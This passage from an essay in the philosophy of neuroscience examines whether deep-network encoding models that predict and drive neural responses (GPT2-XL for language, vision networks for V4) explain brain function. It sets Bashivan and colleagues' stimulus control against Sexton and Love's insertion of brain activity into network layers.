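Tuckute and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to language. They fitted an encoding model from GPT2-XL to the responses of five people to 1,000 varied sentences, then used it to select new sentences expected to produce very strong or very weak responses in the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. Responses depended heavily on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, which suggests that fairly simple properties account for much of the control over them.

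Grujičić and Illari accept that Bashivan and colleagues predicted and controlled neural activity, but not that they explained what V4 does. The experiment traces causes from the picture to the neurons, but doesn't follow the neurons' effects on later areas or on the monkey's ability to recognize things. Driving neurons beyond their usual range may also reveal little about how they normally work. Bashivan and colleagues called control an important test of understanding, but the scientists could use the knowledge in the network without understanding it themselves.

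The two systems of lights described earlier illustrate the gap. A researcher who had only system B, the rotated copy, as a model of system A could fit a linear map and use it to find the display that activates A's first unit and leaves the second at zero. That display is the left light alone, and it works perfectly. The researcher has complete control of A, yet the next stages after A and B may still perform different functions. Stimulus control thoroughly tests the input side of a role, but it does not test downstream use or the effect of removal, and it constrains the operation only as far as the responses do.

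### Brain activity inside a network

In a 2022 study also discussed by Grujičić and Illari, Sexton and Love used a linear map to translate recorded brain activity into the format of a network layer. They then replaced the layer's own activity with the translation and ran the rest of the network. If the network still classifies the object in the picture correctly, the brain region must contain information in a form that the later layers can use. An ordinary score gives equal credit for information that is irrelevant to the task.

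Activity from every area of the ventral stream, even the early areas that usually match early layers, worked best when inserted into the network's late layers. Sexton and Love concluded that early areas also carry some information about object category, probably because later areas send signals back to them.

Grujičić and Illari see a conflict between two studies. Bashivan and colleagues followed the usual order and controlled V4 with a layer chosen to correspond to it, whereas Sexton and Love's results assign V4 to a late layer. Both studies use a linear map and an intervention, yet they locate the same operations in different places. If the aim is to find the mechanism of object recognition, at least one of these assignments needs revising, and the experiments don't determine which.

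The conflict may be milder than this. Success with one layer doesn't show that another would have failed, and the two studies test V4 in different ways. Most of V4's activity could follow shapes and textures, which a middle layer describes best, while a smaller part carries category information that a late layer can use. Sexton and Love say the same about the regions they studied. If so, no single layer corresponds to V4, because the best match depends on whether a researcher wants to drive the neurons or use their output.

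Sexton and Love's design comes closest to testing downstream use, but it tests only how the network's later stages use the signal. It remains open whether later areas in the monkey or human brain use V4 activity in the same way. Grujičić and Illari suggest building networks on an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which area, instead of training a network first and looking for matches afterwards. A failed intervention would then count against that hypothesis, whereas at present a researcher can respond to a failure by choosing another layer.
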